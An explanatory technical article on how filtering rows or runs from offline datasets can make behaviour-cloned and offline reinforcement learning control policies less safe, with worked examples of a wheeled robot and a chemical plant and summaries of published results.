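# Safety risks of filtering transitions from the data used to train offline control policies

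## Offline control policies and the data they learn from

An offline control policy is a rule for choosing actions that a computer learns entirely from recorded data, without trying any actions itself. The data may be logs of a robot's earlier drives, hospital charts, or readings from a chemical plant's control room. Two families of methods produce such policies. Behaviour cloning trains the policy to copy the recorded actions. Offline reinforcement learning also uses the recorded outcomes, and searches for a policy that would collect a high total reward. Older texts call this batch reinforcement learning. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, preferred "offline" because "batch" already had another meaning in machine learning, and later work has mostly followed them.

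Before training, someone usually cleans the records by removing failed runs, outliers, idle stretches, incomplete entries and apparent duplicates. Any rule that removes data in this way is a filter. Filtering matters for safety because the policy will later act on real machines and people, and the remaining data is its only source of information about them.

### What one row holds

In *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, for example, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small wheeled robot to reach a goal in a cluttered room. The robot measures the distance to nearby obstacles with a laser scanner and chooses an action five times a second. The state consists of the scanner readings, the distance and direction of the goal, and the robot's current speeds. The action is a commanded forward speed and turning speed. The robot receives a bonus for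 reaching the goal, a penalty for a collision, and, on every other step, a small reward proportional to how much closer it got to the goal.

The rows below follow that scheme with invented numbers. The robot earns 10 points per metre gained and loses 20 for a collision, and the distance to the nearest box replaces the full laser scan. At its top speed of half a metre per second, the robot covers ten centimetres in one step.

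| Row | State (s) | Action (a) | Reward (r) | Next state (s′) | Run over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | box 0.28 m ahead, goal 3.00 m away | straight on, 0.5 m/s | +1.0 | box 0.18 m ahead, goal 2.90 m away | no |
| 2 | box 0.18 m ahead, goal 2.90 m away | straight on, 0.5 m/s | +1.0 | box 0.08 m ahead, goal 2.80 m away | no |
| 3 | box 0.08 m ahead, goal 2.80 m away | straight on, 0.5 m/s | −20 | touching the box | yes, collision |
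| 4 (another run) | box 0.18 m ahead, goal 2.90 m away | slow to 0.1 m/s, turn hard left | +0.1 | box 0.17 m away, goal 2.89 m away | no |

Each row is one transition, written (s, a, r, s′). Rows 1 to 3 are, in order, the last three transitions of a trajectory, which is the sequence of transitions from a single run. The behaviour policy is whoever or whatever chose the recorded actions. It was another trained controller in Wang and colleagues' work, and it is the physicians in hospital records.

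Most learning algorithms discard the order of the transitions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) describes the usual procedure, which cuts each trajectory into separate (s, a, r, s′) tuples and treats them as independent draws. The only remaining link between row 1 and row 2 is that the next state in row 1 is the state in row 2. If a filter deletes row 2, the file shows no gap, since every remaining row is complete and well formed. This is one reason the damage done by a filter is easy to miss.

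Row 3 is a terminal transition, the last step of a run that ended in success or failure. Other runs stop only because time ran out. In *Gymnasium*, the paper on a widely used reinforcement learning library, Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) call the first kind of ending termination and the second truncation. No reward can come after termination, so the value of what follows is zero, whereas after truncation the algorithm has to estimate what would have followed. They give the example of a race car finishing its last lap. If the finish counts as termination, the policy loses no reward by crossing the line in a way that would cause a crash a moment later. Counting it as truncation gives the policy a reason to drive as though the race went on.

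*SegBench-GC* (2026) repeats the warning that offline data must distinguish time limits from true terminal states. If a cleaning script marked a collision as a timeout, training would treat the robot as able to continue after the crash.

Terminal rows are also easy to lose by accident. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that in D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, the next state of a terminal row is only a placeholder value. A filter for implausible next states could therefore delete the ends of runs and little else. Grouping actions into fixed-length blocks creates a similar risk when a run ends in the middle of a block. *Discrete Flow Matching for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) padded and kept these incomplete blocks because dropping them would have removed the terminal transitions.

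### Learning by copying

Behaviour cloning is supervised learning with the state as input and the recorded action as the target. For continuous actions, *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the usual training objective as the average of ‖π(s) − a‖² over the dataset, where π(s) is the action the policy proposes in state s and a is the recorded action. The objective does not include the reward r or the next state s′.

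A clone of the four rows above would thus copy the drive into the box as readily as the turn away from it. It might even do something worse that neither driver chose. Rows 2 and 4 start from the same state, and the action with the smallest average squared error is halfway between theirs, at 0.3 metres per second and half a turn, which may well clip the corner of the box. Richer models can represent both actions separately, but cloning still doesn't train them to prefer the one that ended well. Outcomes influence a clone only if somebody filters or weights the rows. This is the main reason people filter before cloning, and it is a good reason.

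### Learning from outcomes

Offline reinforcement learning uses the reward column to try to maximize the discounted total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Wang and colleagues set γ to 0.99. At five steps a second, a reward twenty seconds away then counts for about 37 percent as much as an immediate one.

The Q-value Q(s, a) is the estimated discounted total from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. Q-learning, the classic method, goes through the rows again and again and moves each estimate towards a target:

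r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. For a terminal transition, the second term is zero, so the target is r.

Row 3 is terminal, so its value is −20. Row 2 leads to the state where row 3 starts, and the only action recorded there is driving on, so row 2 gets 1 + 0.99 × (−20) = −18.8. This moves the penalty back one step. Row 1 leads to a state with two recorded actions, driving on (−18.8) and turning. If the run in row 4 went on to reach the goal, and its later rows give the turn a value of +30, then the maximum is the turn's value and row 1 gets 1 + 0.99 × 30 = 30.7. Approaching the box gets a high value because it is still possible to turn away.

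Deleting row 4 lowers the value of row 1 to 1 + 0.99 × (−18.8), about −17.6, although the contents of row 1 are unchanged. Deleting row 3 instead leaves no recorded action in the state that follows row 2. The algorithm then falls back on its own guess, whose error researchers call extrapolation error, and the −20 no longer affects the values of the rows before it. (A coherent batch, in which every non-terminal next state also appears as a state with its own recorded action, has no such gaps.) The value of a row depends on the rows recorded for its next state, and through them on much later rows. Filtering each row by its own contents does not account for this dependence.

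### Support and pessimism

The support of a dataset is the set of states and actions that occur in it. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) defines support separately for each state, as the set of actions that each make up more than a small fraction ε of the actions recorded in that state. A state that never occurs in the dataset has empty support.

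The threshold matters for rare manoeuvres. If drivers braked in 20 of 1,000 recorded visits to a state and ε is one percent, braking is in the support. A filter that deletes eleven of those twenty rows removes braking from the support, even though nine examples remain.

Most offline methods handle thin data pessimistically, giving low value to states and actions with few or no records so that the policy avoids them. Jiang and Xie explain the idea with a single choice among several options. Suppose one option has 1,000 trials, an average reward of 7 and a plausible range of 6.8 to 7.2, while another has three trials, an average of 9 and a range of 2 to 16. The second has the higher average, but a pessimistic rule compares the lower ends of the ranges and picks the first. Jiang and Xie show that the rule's choice falls short of the best option by at most the gap between the best option's true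 average reward and the lower end of its range. The data therefore need to cover one good policy well, not every possible policy.

Pessimism protects against actions that are rare in the data, including reckless ones. But it penalizes a rare action whether it is rare because it is foolish or because emergencies are rare. If a filter has removed many records of hard turns, a pessimistic policy is less likely to make one, even in an emergency.

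### Cost and its limit

Many datasets record safety separately from reward. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) published 38 simulated tasks of this kind, called DSRL, in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Each transition has both a reward and a cost, a non-negative number that signals a safety violation. The aim is to maximise the expected total reward R(τ) of a trajectory τ while keeping its expected total cost C(τ) at or below a limit κ. Because the limit applies only to cost, a high reward cannot offset safety violations.

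Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, use cost limits of 20 for simulated walking and swimming robots and 25 for navigation. They count a trajectory as unsafe when its total cost exceeds the limit, and a policy as safe when its average cost does not. Under the limit of 20, a policy with nine runs at zero cost and a tenth at 200 therefore counts as safe, because its average is exactly 20, even though the tenth run is unsafe.

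### Why learn from records at all

Ordinary reinforcement learning proceeds by trial and error, but in some settings the errors are unacceptable. Levine and colleagues give the example of medical treatment, where clinicians would find it hard to let even a fully trained policy treat a patient, and using a partly trained one is out of the question. Jiang and Xie add that accurate simulators of patients are hard to build, so a treatment policy cannot practice freely as a game-playing program can. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) puts robotic surgery and autonomous driving in the same class. Records, however, accumulate while people do their normal work.

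A program that learns offline cannot test its estimates by acting on them. If a program learning online overrates an action, it will eventually try the action, get a bad result and lower its estimate. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) points out that standard algorithms rely on this correction and often fail when they have only a fixed dataset. In offline learning, the mistaken estimate remains at the end of training, and the action is first tried in operation. Bista notes that online learning can be unsafe because it explores, while offline learning can be unsafe because it cannot verify its extrapolations.

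An older result on cloning, which Levine and colleagues reproduce, indicates how large the effect can be. If a clone errs with probability ε in states like the recorded ones, the best general bound on its expected number of mistakes over a run of H steps grows with H²ε. If the learner can instead visit states itself and receive the correct action for each, the bound grows with Hε. For a run of 200 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, ignoring a constant, that is 40 mistakes against 0.2. These are worst cases, and real clones often do much better. Mistakes can still compound, because a single one carries the policy into a state unlike any on record, where its low error rate no longer applies, and it may go on erring until the run ends.

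Some policies now keep learning after deployment. Ni and colleagues describe the classical approach as "learn once, deploy as-is" and argue that it no longer fits practice in robotics and other fields. Later learning helps, but it corrects mistakes only after deployment, when they can already harm people. It also does not reliably undo the effects of filtering. Ni and colleagues warn that actions with almost no probability after offline training are hard to recover, because further training tends to reinforce what the policy already does.

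### Deleting rows, deleting runs, and weighting

A transition-level filter removes single rows, and a trajectory-level filter removes whole runs. In the robot data, a rule that drops rows with a reward below −10, perhaps to get rid of outliers, deletes row 3 and keeps rows 1 and 2. The remaining rows show the robot collecting points for driving at a box, but not the collision that followed. A rule that keeps only runs that reached the goal deletes rows 1 to 3 together and keeps the turn, so no approach remains without its outcome. However, this rule deletes every collision in the file. It also wastes useful data, because a run of 200 steps that ended in a crash may contain 190 sensible ones.

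The overall retention rate, the share of transitions that remain after filtering, is a poor measure of such losses. Wang and colleagues' training set holds 200,000 transitions, 90 percent from successful runs and 10 percent from runs with a collision. Keeping only the successful runs would retain 90 percent of the transitions but remove every collision. Retention rates are informative only when calculated separately for each kind of data.

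Researchers filter both whole trajectories and single transitions. Haroon and Fleming review percentile cloning, which keeps the trajectories with the highest total reward, and BAIL, which selects single transitions. The DSRL filters of Liu and colleagues discard whole trajectories whose total reward and cost fall in a chosen range.

Haroon and Fleming also compared the levels directly, on fifteen DSRL tasks. Cloning only the trajectories whose cost stayed within the limit produced a safe policy on twelve tasks, while cloning safe segments cut from longer trajectories did so on only two. They suggest that safety depends on manoeuvres of many steps, such as a long swerve around a hazard, and that selecting segments breaks these manoeuvres up. The evidence comes from simulation and from cloning, so it does not establish whether the same is true of methods that learn Q-values.

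Instead of deleting a row, one can give it less weight. A common scheme multiplies each row's influence by exp(A/β), where the advantage A is how much better the action is than what is usual in that state, and β sets how sharply the weights differ. With β = 1, a row with an advantage of −5 has less than one percent of the influence of an average row. For a clone, this is nearly the same as deleting the row, and it can break up manoeuvres in the same way. Haroon and Fleming gave such a scheme exact cost information, but its policies for two simulated walking robots still had costs of 235 and 169 against a limit of 20. On one navigation task, five of eleven weighted versions met the limit, with more reward than the clone of selected trajectories but a smaller safety margin.

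Weighting rows and deleting them can have very different effects in a method that uses Q-values. In implicit Q-learning, which Wang and colleagues build on, the weights apply only when the policy learns which actions to take, and the Q-values are still learned from all the rows. A collision with almost no weight therefore still lowers the value of the steps that led to it, but deleting the collision removes that effect.

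Filtering the same robot data can therefore make a policy safer or more dangerous. Removing the whole failed run stops a clone from copying the drive into the box. If the filter removes only the collision row, both kinds of learner still train on the approach but not on the crash. Anyone who writes or approves a filter needs to know when deleting data makes a policy more dangerous and when it makes it less so.

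## Common filtering rules and the situations each one removes

Filtering is popular because it often works and can save a lot of computing. In *Offline Behavioral Data Selection*, Lei, Cheng and Tao (2025) trained policies to imitate simulated walking robots, and a random 1 to 5 percent of the data was enough to reach 90 percent of full performance. Performance leveled off beyond about 10,000 samples, although the full datasets held hundreds of thousands or millions. A team that trains a policy on such a dataset fifty times, with different settings, spends most of its computing on redundant data.

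Filtering also removes mistakes that a policy would otherwise copy. In *SCIZOR*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) deleted stretches of robot demonstrations that made too little progress, along with near-duplicates. On eight real-robot tasks, deleting 7.9 percent of the data raised the success rate by 32.9 percentage points. The gains in two simulated evaluations were 5.4 and 8.1 points.

Filtering also helps in offline reinforcement learning, where many methods keep the learned policy π close to the behaviour policy π_β by holding a measure of their distance, D(π, π_β), below a threshold. If clumsy drivers produced half the data, this constraint pulls the policy towards clumsy driving. Deleting their runs makes π_β a better policy to stay close to. *Boosting Offline Reinforcement Learning via Data Resampling*, a 2022 paper, gets a similar effect by sampling good runs more often, which leaves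 the support of the data unchanged. Deletion can shrink the support, and the filtering rule determines which situations disappear.

### Low return and failed runs

The simplest rule keeps only successful runs. *OpenVLA* (2024), which introduced a model for controlling robots from camera images and written instructions, replays each human demonstration in a simulator and drops those that fail, because imitation assumes successful examples. This removed 307 of 2,000 demonstrations. *VLA-OS* (2025) reuses the rule. *La-JEPA* (2026) applies it to the same four groups of tasks but drops only 223. The difference presumably comes from the replay, since small changes in a simulator can decide whether a run succeeds. For example, one task starts with a bowl already out of place under newer releases. The rule may therefore remove demonstrations that the human completed successfully.

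Other filters set a threshold on reward. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Constraint Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Sample Filtering*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) compute each run's average reward per step and delete every run that does not exceed the mean of these averages. A variant uses discounted reward. They mixed D4RL runs by random, half-trained and expert controllers, then trained three offline methods, BEAR, TD3+BC and implicit Q-learning (IQL), on the full and the filtered data for the same number of passes. BEAR and TD3+BC constrain the policy as described above. The table gives the average returns on four simulated robots.

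| Method | Data | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAR | full | 3,855 | 657 | 177 | 1,755 |
| BEAR | filtered, average reward | 3,506 | 5,576 | 234 | 3,106 |
| BEAR | filtered, discounted reward | 2,898 | 7,845 | 109 | 3,355 |
| IQL | full | 4,591 | 7,473 | 2,217 | 4,164 |
| IQL | filtered, average reward | 4,695 | 10,155 | 2,101 | 4,278 |
| IQL | filtered, discounted reward | 4,480 | 10,540 | 2,297 | 4,705 |
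| TD3+BC | full | 1,767 | 8,769 | 2,649 | 401 |
| TD3+BC | filtered, average reward | 1,616 | 10,566 | 2,937 | 1,355 |
| TD3+BC | filtered, discounted reward | 1,244 | 10,874 | 2,767 | 3,934 |

Chen and colleagues found that filtering raised the return in 17 of the 24 comparisons, sometimes by a large amount, but lowered it in five of the six on the four-legged Ant, by as much as 30 percent. They measured only average return, not how often a robot fell or how bad its worst run was.

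Filtering by average reward per step can remove safe runs and keep unsafe ones. Suppose a fall ends the run but carries no penalty. A hopper that sprints at 3 points per step and falls after 200 steps outscores one that hops safely for 1,000 steps at 2.5. A threshold of 2.7 keeps the run with the fall and removes the safe one, although the safe run earned 2,500 points in total and the other only 600. The discounted variant gives little weight to the end of a long run. As Chen and colleagues write the formula, the reward at step h carries a weight proportional to hγ^h. With γ = 0.99, about four-fifths of the weight in a 1,000-step run falls on the first 300 steps, so handling a crisis well near the end barely affects the score.

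Reward thresholds tend to remove rescues because rescues follow a bad start. For example, the wheeled robot earns 10 points per metre, not counting the bonus for arriving. A clean three-metre run of 60 steps averages 0.5 points per step. A run that begins wedged between two boxes and needs 200 steps to back out and cover the same three metres averages 0.15. A threshold of 0.4 deletes the second run, even though it succeeded and may be the only record of how to back out.

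### Non-zero cost

A cost filter deletes recorded safety violations so the policy does not learn to commit them. The strictest version deletes every transition with a cost above zero, while a looser one deletes whole runs whose total cost exceeds the limit κ.

Suppose a vehicle strays into a forbidden zone and takes ten steps to drive out, at a cost of 1 per step. The row-level rule deletes the ten steps that show the way out. A run-level rule that limits total cost to 25 keeps them, while a limit of 5 deletes the whole run. Haroon and Fleming found that cost filters can make cloned policies safer, but these filters remove recovery data along with the violations. Wang and colleagues instead keep collision runs and label them separately, because treating them like successful runs can make a policy overcautious or bias it towards unsafe behaviour.

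### Outlying or implausible readings

A broken sensor often reports an extreme value, so people delete rows with values outside a physically possible range, several standard deviations from the mean, or beyond chosen percentiles.

Percentile rules remove a fixed share of the data even when every sensor works. Cutting below the 1st and above the 99th percentile removes 2 percent of rows for a single channel, and about 13 percent for seven channels whose extremes occur independently. The removed rows include the hardest braking and the highest pressures. In a plant's log, a real pressure spike and a faulty gauge reading can look identical in a single row, so a rule that tests one row at a time cannot tell them apart. *La-JEPA* uses the same two percentiles only to scale each channel, mapping them to −1 and 1, which doesn't require deleting any rows.

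### Idle steps

Human operators pause while they demonstrate a task. *OpenVLA* deletes steps in which the arm barely moves or rotates and the gripper does not change. If these steps stayed in the data, the trained policy could freeze indefinitely, because it chooses each action from the current situation alone. When it copies a pause, the situation stays the same, so it pauses again.

An emergency stop also counts as idle under this test. Each action in this kind of data is a small change in the arm's position and angle, so a command to stop is all zeros from the first moment. Waiting for someone to move a hand out of the way looks the same. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that six robot policies all started moving in every episode when the instruction was empty. They attribute this to training data that lacks examples of holding still,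 both because stationary steps are deleted and because each demonstration begins with an instruction and ends when the task is done.

The progress filter of Zhang and colleagues removes more than pauses because it penalizes any shortfall in progress. A model compares the first and last images of a two-second stretch and estimates how many seconds of normal progress separate them. Any shortfall below two seconds counts against the steps in that stretch. Half of a step's score comes from these shortfalls and half from the average for its whole run, and the filter deletes steps that score above 0.58. Zhang and colleagues chose this threshold by trying different deletion rates on two datasets and comparing success rates, the only outcome they report. The filter deleted 29.3 percent of one dataset and 4.7 percent of another.

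When they inspected the deleted stretches, they found mostly slow motion, failed grasps and pauses. They acknowledge that the method assumes steady progress and does poorly on tasks such as waiting for food to cook. It would probably also delete slow, careful movement near a person. Recoveries could also be deleted, because the formula carries earlier shortfalls forward and so penalizes the first steps after a failed grasp partly for the failure itself.

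### Duplicates and low-information samples

Thousands of near-identical steps slow training and outweigh unusual ones, so deleting some of them can help a policy learn rare events. Zhang and colleagues group short stretches by their video and actions, then delete any stretch whose similarity to another in its group exceeds 0.99. As they describe the rule, it deletes both members of a matching pair, so a dataset with only two emergency stops would lose both if they were nearly identical.

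Random thinning can remove every example of a rare event. If an event occurs in eight rows and someone keeps a random 10 percent of the data, the chance that none of the eight remain is 0.9⁸, or about 43 percent. More elaborate methods are designed to keep the rows most useful for training.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer May Be Better*, select whole runs with a method called ReDOR. It relies on gradients, which give the direction and size of the change that a piece of data would make to the learner's parameters. ReDOR looks for a small set S of runs, with weights w_i, that keeps this error small:

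‖Σ_{i∈S} w_i ∇L_i − ∇L‖

Here ∇L_i is the gradient from run i and ∇L is the gradient from the full dataset. ReDOR adds one run at a time, choosing the one that best matches the remaining gap between the selected runs' gradient and ∇L, and repeats the selection at 50 stages of training. It calculates the gradients from the recorded returns rather than from Q-learning targets, which shift as the learner improves. A further constraint, set at the top 50 percent of returns, favours runs with higher returns.

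On six tasks in which a simulated ant must find its way through a maze, policies trained on the ReDOR subset beat those trained on all the data every time. In one maze the scores were 84.9 and 70.0, against 43.6 for a random subset of the same size. (D4RL scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert.)

In a plot of the selected HalfCheetah data, Yang and colleagues identify seven clusters of behaviour, one of which is falling, and observe that ReDOR is "less concerned with the falling data". They offer this as an explanation for the higher scores. But they measured only average return, so we don't know whether their policies fall more often or cope worse once they lose balance.

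Shihab, Akter and colleagues (2026), in *CODS*, select single transitions by their Bellman residual, the gap between a row's current Q-value and its target:

|δ| = |r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)|

The selector starts by training a Q-function on a random 2 percent of the data. In each of five rounds, it adds another 1.6 percent of the data, choosing the rows with the largest residuals, and retrains. For example, if the Q-function's current estimate for driving at a box is +5 and the target is −18.8, the residual is 23.8 and the row ranks high. The resulting 10 percent stays fixed, and every later policy trains on it from scratch.

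Across 20 combinations of D4RL dataset and learning method, policies trained on the subset kept 96.6 percent of the score reached with the full training pool. They scored lower in all 20, by 2.8 points on average, while policies trained on random subsets of equal size scored about 30 points lower. Shihab and colleagues excluded one maze combination because the learner failed even with the full pool.

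The maze results show how much a few steps can affect the score. Conservative Q-learning, a pessimistic method, scored 61.2 with the full pool, 58.0 with the CODS subset and 10.1 with a random subset. Shihab and colleagues then replaced the CODS subset's bottleneck steps, those in cells that every route to the goal must cross, with otherwise similar steps from elsewhere, and the score dropped to 49.7. When they replaced the same number of steps at random, the score was 56.9.

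A large residual can also come from a recording error. Corrupting 10 percent of the rewards lowered the CODS score in this maze from 58.0 to 27.8, and limiting the influence of extreme residuals raised it only to 45.4. An emergency that ends in a large penalty probably has a good chance of being selected, because the learner didn't predict the penalty, but a smooth rescue with ordinary rewards may have a small residual and be filtered out.

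Chance also affects which transitions are removed. In the maze task, two subsets selected with different random seeds shared only a little over half their rows, though average returns varied far less. One subset could therefore contain a rare rescue that the other lacks, and their average returns might barely differ. Shihab and colleagues report average returns with careful error estimates, but no costs, falls or worst-case results.

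The time saved depends on how many training runs reuse the selected data. On one dataset, selection took 3.0 hours and cut each training run from 1.8 hours to 0.18. Twenty runs took 6.6 hours in total instead of 36, and the policy scored about 90 percent as high as with the full pool. For a single run, selection takes more time than it saves. Estimates of ReDOR's selection time differ widely. Yang and colleagues report eight minutes for a version of the same dataset, while Shihab and colleagues report 4.5 hours. The shorter figure may leave out the training that produces the 50 stages, which ReDOR loads from storage.

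### Incomplete records

Computing a Q-learning target requires a reward and, unless the run has ended, a next state. Cleaning scripts therefore drop rows with missing fields, runs with too many missing fields, or runs below a minimum length. But emergencies cause missing data, since a collision can knock out a sensor and hospital staff treating a collapsing patient may not stop to chart a reading. A minimum length also removes the runs that failed soonest.

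Data preparation can also create incomplete records, for example, when a run ends partway through a fixed-length block of actions. *La-JEPA* keeps examples up to the end of each run and ignores only the missing targets during training.

### Rarely seen state-action pairs

People remove rare state-action pairs because a few examples give an unreliable value estimate, and because an action that almost nobody took may be a mistake or a typing error. The rule usually keeps a pair only if it reaches a minimum count or a minimum share of the actions taken in that state. In hospital records, such a rule can delete unusual treatments given to unusual patients.

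Whether a minimum-count rule removes a rare event depends on the length of the log. If an emergency manoeuvre occurs once in 10,000 steps, a log of 50,000 steps contains about five examples, and a minimum of ten removes them all. A log of 200,000 steps contains about twenty, so the same rule keeps them.

Lei and colleagues instead favoured states that were rare in the data but had high Q-values. With 1,024 samples from one Walker2d dataset, this scored 57.0, compared with 47.8 for random selection and 3.6 for keeping the steps with the highest rewards. So pruning rare states may be a mistake even if only average performance matters. However, Lei and colleagues had first replaced the recorded actions with those of a trained policy, so their rare states were paired with good actions, which isn't guaranteed in raw logs.

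### Why average return can hide a worse emergency response

A policy's average score weights each situation by how often it occurs. Suppose one run in 1,000 meets an emergency. A policy trained on the unfiltered data earns 90 points in an ordinary run and 50 in an emergency. A policy trained on the filtered data earns 95 in an ordinary run, because the filter removed the clumsy examples, and −200 in an emergency, because it also removed the rescues. Filtering therefore raises the average from 89.96 to 94.7.

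More generally, if emergencies make up a share p of runs, and filtering gains the policy g points in each ordinary run but loses it l points in each emergency, the average return rises whenever (1 − p)g > pl. With p = 0.001 and g = 5, the policy could lose up to 4,995 points in each emergency before its average fell. Anyone who tunes a filter's threshold on average return will tend to accept such losses without noticing them.

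More test runs help less than one might expect. Ten runs have about a 1 percent chance of including the emergency. Shihab and colleagues averaged about 1,500 runs for each subset score, enough to expect one or two emergencies. Each emergency would lower the average by only about 0.2 points, while their scores for the same selection method typically varied by 1 to 4 points between trained policies.

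## How a policy acts in states whose data were removed

A policy can still encounter an emergency after records of similar emergencies were removed from its training data. It will still choose an action, because a neural network produces an output for any input, and the output usually doesn't indicate that similar records were missing. How it chooses that action depends on whether it learned by copying recorded actions or from Q-values.

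### Cloned policies

In states whose data were removed, a cloned policy extrapolates from the states that remain. Suppose a filter has deleted every record in which the wheeled robot came within 0.3 metres of an obstacle. In the remaining records, drivers slow down as they approach, from 0.5 metres per second at a distance of 0.5 metres to 0.3 metres per second at 0.3 metres. One network might continue this trend and slow to 0.08 metres per second when a box is 0.08 metres away. Another might level off at 0.3 metres per second and hit the box within two steps. Both networks fit the remaining records perfectly, so the training objective does not favour either.

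One mistake also tends to lead to others. The quadratic bound on this compounding error, mentioned earlier, comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here J is the expected total cost over T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and π* is the demonstrator's policy. The error rate ε is the probability that the clone π chooses a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. At each of the T steps, the clone has a chance of about ε of making its first mistake. In the worst case, it then incurs a cost of 1 on every remaining step, of which there are at most T.

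Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the bound is tight, meaning that on some tasks the loss does grow with the square of the task length T. Because the loss can't exceed T, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as the smaller of T and T²ε. For a 200-step task, T²ε reaches T at an error rate ε of only 0.5%.

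If the training and test data both come from the filtered dataset, the measured ε leaves out the clone's errors in the deleted states. Suppose those states made up 1 percent of the demonstrator's steps, and the clone errs in half of them but in only 0.1 percent of the remaining states. The true ε is then about 0.6 percent, six times the measured figure. Over 200 steps, this raises the bound from 40 to its maximum of 200.

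The damage a mistake does depends on whether the demonstrator could recover from it. Ross and colleagues give a second bound, J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε, with ε measured in the states the clone visits. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the demonstrator can get back on course within a few steps, u is a small constant and the loss grows only in proportion to T. If mistakes are irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the growth is quadratic again. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger to keep ε low in the states the clone visits. It runs the clone, asks the demonstrator for the right action in each state the clone reaches, and adds the answers to the training data. A filter that deletes recoveries instead removes examples of the right action after a mistake.

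These bounds suit a choice from a short list of actions, where a clone can match the demonstrator exactly. When the action is continuous, such as a steering angle or valve position, the clone will always be slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task. Their result also covers offline reinforcement learning. For example, if a one-millimetre error grows by 10 percent at every step, it reaches about 12 centimetres after 50 steps. If errors instead shrink by 10 percent per step, a policy that adds a new millimetre at every step never strays more than a centimetre.

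Whether a change of algorithm can prevent this depends on the machine. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) studied action chunking, in which a policy carries out a short sequence of actions before observing the state again. They proved that long enough chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if disturbances die out by themselves, as they do in a robot arm whose motors hold a commanded position. If disturbances grow by themselves, as in a machine that has to balance, no algorithm that learns only from the expert's undisturbed runs can prevent exponential growth in the worst case.

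The data then have to show how the expert corrects errors. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues obtain such data by adding small random disturbances to the expert's actions in some runs and recording the action the expert intended. Simchowitz and colleagues similarly conclude that plain cloning works if the expert's recorded states are sufficiently spread out. A filter for outliers or jerky motion could easily remove these runs as faulty and leave only the smooth ones, in which the expert had no errors to correct.

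### Policies trained with Q-values

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) introduced the term extrapolation error, for a learner's wrong estimates about missing data, in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. They proved that Q-learning on a fixed dataset finds the correct values for a slightly different world, in which the probability of each next state is its frequency in the data. In that world, any state-action pair missing from the data leads to an artificial end state, with a reward equal to the pair's initial Q-value. *Frictional Q-Learning* (Kim and Lee, 2026) still uses the same construction.

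For example, the operator of a plant in normal state A can run it slow, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or fast, which gives a reward of 2 and leads to overpressure, state B. In B, the operator can vent, for a reward of −10, or continue, for a reward of −100, and either action ends the episode. The discount γ is 0.9. With full data, the best action in B is to vent, so Q(A, fast) = 2 + 0.9 × (−10) = −7. Q(A, slow) is 1, so the policy runs the plant slow.

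Suppose a filter deletes both of B's rows, perhaps because their pressure readings looked implausible. The row that leads from A to B stays in the file, and its target must be calculated from the initial values for B because no others are available.

| Data | Initial Q-values | Q(A, slow) | Q(A, fast) | Choice in A | Q(B, vent) | Q(B, continue) | Choice in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| full | any | 1 | −7 | slow | −10 | −100 | vent |
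| B's rows deleted | 0 | 1 | 2 | fast | 0 | 0 | no preference |
| B's rows deleted | −50 | 1 | −43 | slow | −50 | −50 | no preference |

With initial values of 0, the policy runs fast and enters B, where its estimates do not favor venting. If it picks an action there at random, running fast is worth 2 + 0.9 × (−55) = −47.5, although its estimated value is 2. Any initial value above about −1.1 leads to the same choice in A. Zero is an optimistic starting point rather than a neutral one for a state where every action has a negative value.

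With initial values of −50, the policy avoids actions that lead to B, much as a pessimistic method would. But a stuck valve or a surge from another unit can still push the plant into overpressure. The policy then has two actions with equal values of −50, although the actual penalty for one is ten times that for the other. Giving every action in a state the same low value discourages the policy from entering that state but does not help it choose an action there.

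Fujimoto and colleagues also derived a formula for how the error spreads. If error(s, a) is the true value minus the learned one, then for a policy π

error(s, a) = Σ [p(s′) − p_B(s′)] × [r + γQ_B(s′, π(s′))] + γ Σ p(s′) × error(s′, π(s′))

Both sums run over the possible next states s′, where p(s′) is the true probability of reaching s′ from s with action a, p_B(s′) is its frequency in the data, and Q_B is the learned value. For running fast in A, p_B matches p, so the first sum is zero. The error for venting in B is −10 when the initial values are 0, so the second sum is 0.9 × (−10) = −9. The total is therefore −9, which is the difference between the true value of −7 and the learned value of 2. An intact row can thus have a badly wrong value because of a deletion one or many steps later. With γ = 0.99, about 60 percent of an error remains 50 steps before the gap.

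Deleting only one of B's rows can be worse than deleting both. If the filter removes just the "continue" row, a learner with initial values of 0 keeps that untested value for continuing but learns a value of −10 for venting. It enters B and continues, receiving a reward of −100. A learner restricted to recorded actions would vent instead.

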